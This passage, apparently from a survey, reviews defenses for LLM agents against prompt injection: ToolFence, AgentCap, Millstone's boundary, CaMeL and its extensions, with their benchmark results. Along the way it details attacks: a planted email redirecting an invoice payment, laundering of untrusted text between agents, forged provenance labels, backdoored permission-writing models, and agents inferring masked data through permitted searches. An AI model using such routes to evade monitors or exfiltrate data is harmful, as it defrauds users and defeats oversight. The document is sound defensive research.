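$D$ is the depth of the smallest organizational unit that contains both resources, and $F$ ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. For a finance record and an engineering record in the same division, with $D=1$ and $F=1.75$, the distance is about 0.22. The example limits each agent to a total of 0.5. The requester and the decider both stay within this limit, even when their totals include the actions of agents they could influence. A separate test flags the pair because one agent can influence the other, which controls its access.

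This method can show a company which pairs of agents to review, but it can't prove that an attack would work. It doesn't track what information passes between the agents or in what order they act. Two actions on the same resource also have a distance of zero, even if one reads a record and the other deletes it. Parisel tested the theory only on the invented company.

Experiments suggest that the problem is hard to detect one action at a time. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) had nine models judge pairs of runs that followed the rules separately but broke a company-wide policy together. The models almost always approved the runs when shown one at a time, and flagged them when shown both. A monitor therefore has to compare agents' actions across runs, or refuse some harmless actions to be safe.

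### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Most of the attacks that still succeeded against PRISM involved tasks that required write permission, so removing that permission would have stopped the task as well as the attack. MiniScope has the same limit, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within what the user has granted, such as calling a permitted tool with the wrong recipient.

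Restricting a tool's arguments reduces the problem only when the software can know the right values in advance. If the employee asks the assistant to pay invoice 1047 rather than just read it, the assistant needs the payment tool, and the account number may have to come from the invoice. In that case, someone who has altered the invoice can choose where the money goes. The payment would pass even a very strict limit on permissions, because it uses one tool, once, for the invoice the employee named. To stop it, other software would have to check the account number, for example against the supplier's earlier payments.

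## ToolFence and AgentCap: checking each command outside the model

A payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief can use the same tool for the same amount, so a useful check has to examine the values in each call and where they came from.

Agent software often leaves this out. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a paper on confused deputies in agent frameworks, reportedly found that three frameworks restrict which tools a model can use but by default don't check any of the values it puts in a call. A developer can add a check by hand, as Quarkslab did for the patient ID in FailMed. That was easy because the login session already held the correct ID. But when the correct account number is in an invoice the agent hasn't opened, the software has nothing to compare the model's value with.

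ToolFence and AgentCap are experimental systems meant to solve this more general problem. In ToolFence, a model writes new permissions for every task. In AgentCap, people write a policy in advance, and software issues a short-lived token for each action.

### Writing permissions before the agent reads anything

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) starts with an isolated model that receives only the user's request and the operator's own descriptions of the tools. Because the model never receives emails, web pages or tool results, text planted in them can't influence it. The operator keeps its own descriptions because a tool's supplier could hide instructions in the public ones.

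The isolated model writes a list of permissions for the task. Each permission is a tuple, or fixed list of parts:

$$\gamma = (\text{tool}, op, ef, r, E, \kappa, \{p_i \mapsto \beta_i\})$$

- $\text{tool}$ and $op$ are the tool and the operation it performs.
- $ef$ is the kind of effect, such as reading, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
- $r$ states whether the agent can reuse the permission.
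- $E$ is the evidence that the call has to match, such as the order that a verification code belongs to.
- $\kappa$ is the budget, the number of times the agent may make the call.
- $p_i \mapsto \beta_i$ gives each parameter $p_i$ a binding $\beta_i$, a rule about where its value may come from.

There are three kinds of binding. An attested value must exactly match one in the user's request or in a trusted record that the software fixed before the task began. A derived value must come from a specified field of a specified tool's output during the current session. A free value is one the agent may choose, because it gives nobody any authority.

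Ordinary software then corrects the model's list. It takes the effect and the reuse setting from the operator's reviewed catalog of tools, so the model can't mislabel a payment as a harmless read. It also checks that any words the model cites from the request appear there.

### One invoice and two account numbers

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay $100 to the account given in invoice 1047. The isolated model writes a permission for one payment. The amount is attested, because the employee stated it, and the recipient is derived from the invoice's account field.

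The agent opens the invoice, which gives account A. It also reads an email from an attacker, who claims that the supplier has moved to account B. The email misleads the model, which proposes a payment of $100 to B. Before the payment tool runs, a monitor made of ordinary code evaluates

$$g = \text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa^{\text{free}} > 0),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $\kappa^{\text{free}}$ is the number of uses left. The monitor refuses the call if any part is false.

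| Check | Payment to account A | Payment to account B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The task has reached the payment | The task has reached the payment |
| Tool and effect | Permitted | Permitted |
| Amount | 100, as in the request | 100, as in the request |
| Recipient | From the invoice | From the email, so refused |
| Budget | One use left | One use left |

The outcome depends only on the recipient field, so the monitor doesn't have to recognize the email as malicious, even if the email has fully convinced the agent. Once the agent has paid account A, the budget is used up, so the monitor would also refuse a second payment to A.

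Li and colleagues describe the monitor as a guarded colored Petri net, a standard way to model a process, in which tokens carry data and move only when a condition is met. Tool results can supply a value that an existing permission requires, but they can't create a permission.

If the attacker had altered the invoice itself, the payment would still have gone through, because account B would have come from the permitted source.

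### Steps that nobody foresaw

Permissions written in advance sometimes omit a legitimate step. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to an email and attach a file, which the agent may first have to find on a drive. In ToolFence, a call without a permission goes to a reviewer, another isolated model. The reviewer receives the request and the general form of the missing permission, including where each value must come from, but not the values. If it approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the monitor checks the actual values. ToolFence also stores the approved form, without any values, so that later tasks need fewer reviews.

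Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version with Llama 3.3 70B on a set of attacks that combined planted text with poisoned memory. Removing the checks on bindings raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent and hardly changed task completion. Removing the reviewer lowered task completion from 44.3 to 35.8 percent and hardly changed attack success. Asking a model to judge every call was worse than the full system on both measures and took twice as long.

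### AgentCap's token for each action

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, follow Hardy's answer to the confused deputy more literally, by putting each permission into an object that nobody can forge. People first write a policy for the application. When the agent's model proposes a call, it also declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

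- The tool is in the catalog.
- The policy allows the tool for the declared purpose.
- Protected values, such as a payment's recipient, have an acceptable source.
- The agent has completed any required earlier steps.
- The agent holds no other token that the policy forbids combining with this one.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The system hasn't shut the agent off.

The signed token names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the purpose. A separate gateway in front of the tool verifies the signature and checks that the token belongs to this agent, matches the call, and hasn't expired or run out of uses. In the example policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

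The declared purpose offers limited protection, because a misled model can declare that it is paying a bill while it pays a thief. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the declaration only to prevent the agent from using a token for another purpose, not as evidence of good behavior. In the invoice example, the check on the recipient's source blocks the payment. The policy marks email as untrusted, so if account B appears only in an email, the policy engine issues no token.

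AgentCap's policy sets the trusted sources once for the whole application, whereas ToolFence sets them for each task. If the AgentCap policy also marks invoices as untrusted, AgentCap would block even the legitimate payment to account A, although the employee asked the agent to take the account number from the invoice. The policy's author has to foresee such requests.

The trust score could also cause trouble. It starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7. Each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. The example bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so one refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, would block payments until

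$$1 - 0.44 \times 0.99^{n} \ge 0.8,$$

which takes $n = 79$ normal outcomes. With these settings, an attacker who can't steal money might still stop a company from paying its bills, by planting text that provokes a single refused call. A lower threshold would avoid this but would contain a misbehaving agent more slowly.

AgentCap is stricter than most agent software about sub-agents. An agent can pass a sub-agent a token only for the same action and resource as its own token, and the new token can't allow more uses or last longer. In controlled tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to exceed these limits or to use a token from an unrelated session. Other software checks the policy for mistakes before deployment. In one policy, it found that two conflicting rules prevented any agent from getting permission to delete customers.

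### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024 with 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. The agent uses simulated tools whose effects persist during the task. Attackers place instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. Software then checks the simulation's final state, for example whether money has reached the attacker's account. The benchmark measures the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

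Each user task is paired with each attack goal from the same setting. In the version used for AgentCap, this gives

$$40 \times 14 + 16 \times 9 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 = 949$$

attacks. Li and colleagues used a version with fewer attack goals in the workspace, for a total of 629. In 85 of those, the attacker needs only tools that the user's task also needs, and changes a value such as the recipient. Narrowing the set of tools, as PRISM does, can't stop these 85.

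| System and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defense | Change in tasks completed when there was no attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0% | −2.0 points | 1.63 times the normal time |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0% | −23.2 points | 12.95 times the normal time |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | −3.1 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | −7.2 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |

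The ToolFence and CaMeL rows come from the same test, so they can be compared. The average run took 6.3 seconds without a defense, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. AgentCap's checks are so fast partly because people do the slow work of writing the policy beforehand. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the tools and the benchmark's own user tasks, though they didn't change it after seeing results. A company's policy would have to handle requests its author had never seen, so it might block more legitimate work than theirs did.

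AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o had three causes. In some, the policy didn't protect the value that the attacker chose. In others, the value came through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. In the rest, the attacker tried only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

A score of zero on AgentDojo is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the benchmark without any defense. The attacks use fixed wording that was not designed to defeat ToolFence or AgentCap. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over many records so that each harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. ToolFence reduced attack success on Qwen3-max from 76.3 to 29.4 percent, the best result of any defense tested. Li and colleagues attribute some of the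 remaining successful attacks to the reviewer, which can be persuaded to approve an overly broad permission.

### Editing what comes back

A check on calls doesn't limit what a permitted call returns. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a support ticket that also contains a password. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a boundary that checks each outgoing call and edits the response before it reaches the agent. The boundary can narrow a query, remove records or fields, mask text, or hold a call until someone approves it.

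The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do. A second policy, for a particular agent, can only narrow those limits. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, so the agent can't claim to be another agent with more access.

Like AgentCap, Millstone uses ordinary software to check calls at the tool boundary and refuses them by default. The main difference is that Millstone's boundary edits data but doesn't track where an argument came from. To stop the payment to account B, the owner would need a rule about the argument's value, such as one that holds any payment to a new recipient for approval.

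Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials on 71 tasks with four models and simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. With six written rules in the prompt, 57.6 percent of trials failed, compared with 0.2 percent with the same rules and the boundary.

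The written rules reduced the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 percent. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1 percent of trials, compared with 55.1 percent without the rules. A second model that reviewed the answers didn't prevent this either, because it acted only after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

The boundary also reduced the share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Ordinary work would probably be affected less, because some of the requests were for things the policy forbade and the researchers chose tasks where the policy should intervene. They didn't measure how much the boundary delayed the agent.

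Hiding a value from the agent doesn't always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another, the agent searched a masked field for different names and learned from the number of matches which names the field contained. Each search was permitted, and none returned the hidden value.

### A planning model that never reads untrusted text

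Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known version. In CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes the whole task as a short program. A reading model handles the outside content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

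*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must message Bob at an address posted in a chat channel. The program fetches the channel's messages, has the reading model extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address. The interpreter stores the address as a variable, and the planning model never sees it. Someone who plants an instruction in the channel therefore can't add a step to the program.

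Attackers might still get the reading model to return a different address. CaMeL deals with this by labeling every value with its sources and who may read it, then checking the labels before each tool call. ToolFence's derived binding serves a similar purpose, but ToolFence lets the agent's model read everything and adjust its plan as it works.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, software that examines every path through the diagram. One rule is

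$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". The program for messaging Bob breaks this rule, because the address comes from the reading model. CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent has fetched a single message, and asks the planning model for a new program. It can also enforce rules about order and completion, for example that an agent must obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network.

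Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks present. In 22 tasks, the program failed to do what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times about whether to allow the program, but in 17 of those cases both blocked a harmless task. Six of CaMeL's 28 policies depend on facts unknown until the program runs, and CaMeLoT leaves those policies to CaMeL.

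CaMeL completed only 43.1 percent of AgentDojo's tasks in Li and colleagues' test, a far smaller share than in the test of PRISM. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither result is a reliable measure of how much CaMeL normally reduces task completion.

### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

The split between planning and reading can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants. The main agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted a request in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

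The note never reaches the main agent's planning model, but that model's program inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treats the whole message as a request from its user, and writes a program that sends Julie the summary and emails the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

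Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planning model reads, and a set of variables, which are hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The variables keep their source labels when they move to the next agent.

The test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9 percent of cases with no defense, in 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Laundering was therefore rare in this test, but it accounted for every attack that got past the separate defenses.

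On a second benchmark, for industrial maintenance, using CaMeL separately in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the already written program did not include.

All of these systems except Millstone's depend on source labels, which an attacker may try to forge. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on text inside the tool's output. Matching each result to the call that produced it fixed this flaw.

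The software also has to keep the labels when an agent condenses a long history to save space. If it drops them, a stranger's claim can look like an established fact. If it labels the whole summary untrusted because one message was, later checks may block almost everything. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately.

### A vague request

The designs that derive permissions from the user's request depend on that request being clear. Oso's request to "clean up" old expenses could mean archiving them or deleting them. ToolFence instructs its isolated model to grant as little permission as possible and to require explicit support in the request for any action that changes something, which should usually rule out deletion. But the model still has to interpret the request, and the monitor will enforce that interpretation even if it is wrong.

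Nikolaou and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a similar task, asking it to read each of AgentDojo's 97 requests and name the tools that would have to change something. Its answers were exactly right for 85 requests and defensible for another 3. These requests all had known solutions, so messages from real users would probably be harder.

AgentCap doesn't interpret the request, so if its policy allows both archiving and deleting for the declared purpose, the agent chooses between them. Asking the user before deleting is probably safest, and Millstone's boundary can enforce this by holding the call.

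### A permitted action that nobody wanted

Source checks do catch one kind of attack that simple per-user checks miss. If a hidden comment told FailMed's assistant to send John's own records to an outside address, ToolFence would block the message because the address doesn't come from John's request or any source he named.

The checks fail when the harmful value comes from a source the user named. In one test, Li and colleagues gave ToolFence 285 unauthorized calls, and it accepted 5. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly found that the number came from the user. AgentCap would probably accept it too, because it trusts values in the request. Tracing where the number came from would not reveal the fraud, but a bank could stop the payment by checking who owns the account.

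### A false identity

ToolFence would have done little to stop the attack on ServiceNow. It assumes that the software has correctly identified the user, and treats whatever that user requests as authorized. If someone posing as an administrator asks for a new administrator account, the isolated model writes a permission to create one, and every value in the call matches the request.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two records for each action, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content came from. An impostor falsifies the start of the authority record but leaves the content record accurate, so checking where the content came from doesn't reveal the impostor. AgentCap's tokens work only for one agent in one session, but this restriction doesn't help if the impostor opened the session.

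Millstone's design offers some protection because only an authorized approver can release a held call, through a channel that the agent can't read. The ServiceNow impostor couldn't have answered on that channel unless the false identity also gave access to it. The trials didn't test this protection because the published prototype can't resume a held call after approval.

### A backdoored model that writes the permissions

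None of these researchers tested a model with a backdoor, and Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't modify the agent's model. How well the designs would work against a backdoor depends on which model has it.

ToolFence should often stop a backdoor in the model that proposes the calls, as in SilentCall. A hidden upload would have no permission, and the reviewer would see no connection to the user's request. Shell commands are an exception, because a single argument holds the whole command. A hidden command passes the check if the agent may write that argument freely, but the agent can do very little programming if the argument has to come from the user's request. Sandboxes and network limits are therefore more useful for coding agents than checks on where an argument came from.

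A backdoor in the model that writes the permissions is more dangerous, because that model reads the user's request, which might contain the trigger. ToolFence's software would still limit the damage. The model couldn't attest the attacker's account number, because the software wouldn't find it in the request. But the model might permit the agent to take an account number from an incoming email, and the attacker could then send an email containing theirs. The reviewer might miss this, because it receives only permissions that are missing from the original list. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini was both the permission writer and the reviewer, so one backdoor could have affected both.

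CaMeLoT offers less protection in this case because it trusts any value that the planning model writes directly into the program. That is reasonable if the model is uncompromised and has received only trusted text. But a backdoored planning model could write the attacker's address into the program, and the rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept it.

People write the policies for AgentCap and for Millstone's boundary, so a backdoored model can't change them, but it can still propose any harmful call that the policy allows. AgentCap's protection then depends on its rule for protected values, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe in two ways. They write that a protected value needs support from trusted material, but also that AgentCap rejects a value supported only by untrusted material. An account number stored in the model's weights appears in neither kind of material, so AgentCap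 would reject it under the first rule but might allow it under the second.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also plan to generate policies automatically, which could let a backdoored model write them. A company could reduce this risk by having two models from different publishers separately list the permissions an agent needs, and granting only those on both lists. The agent would lose any legitimate permission that only one model listed, and a person would have to restore it.
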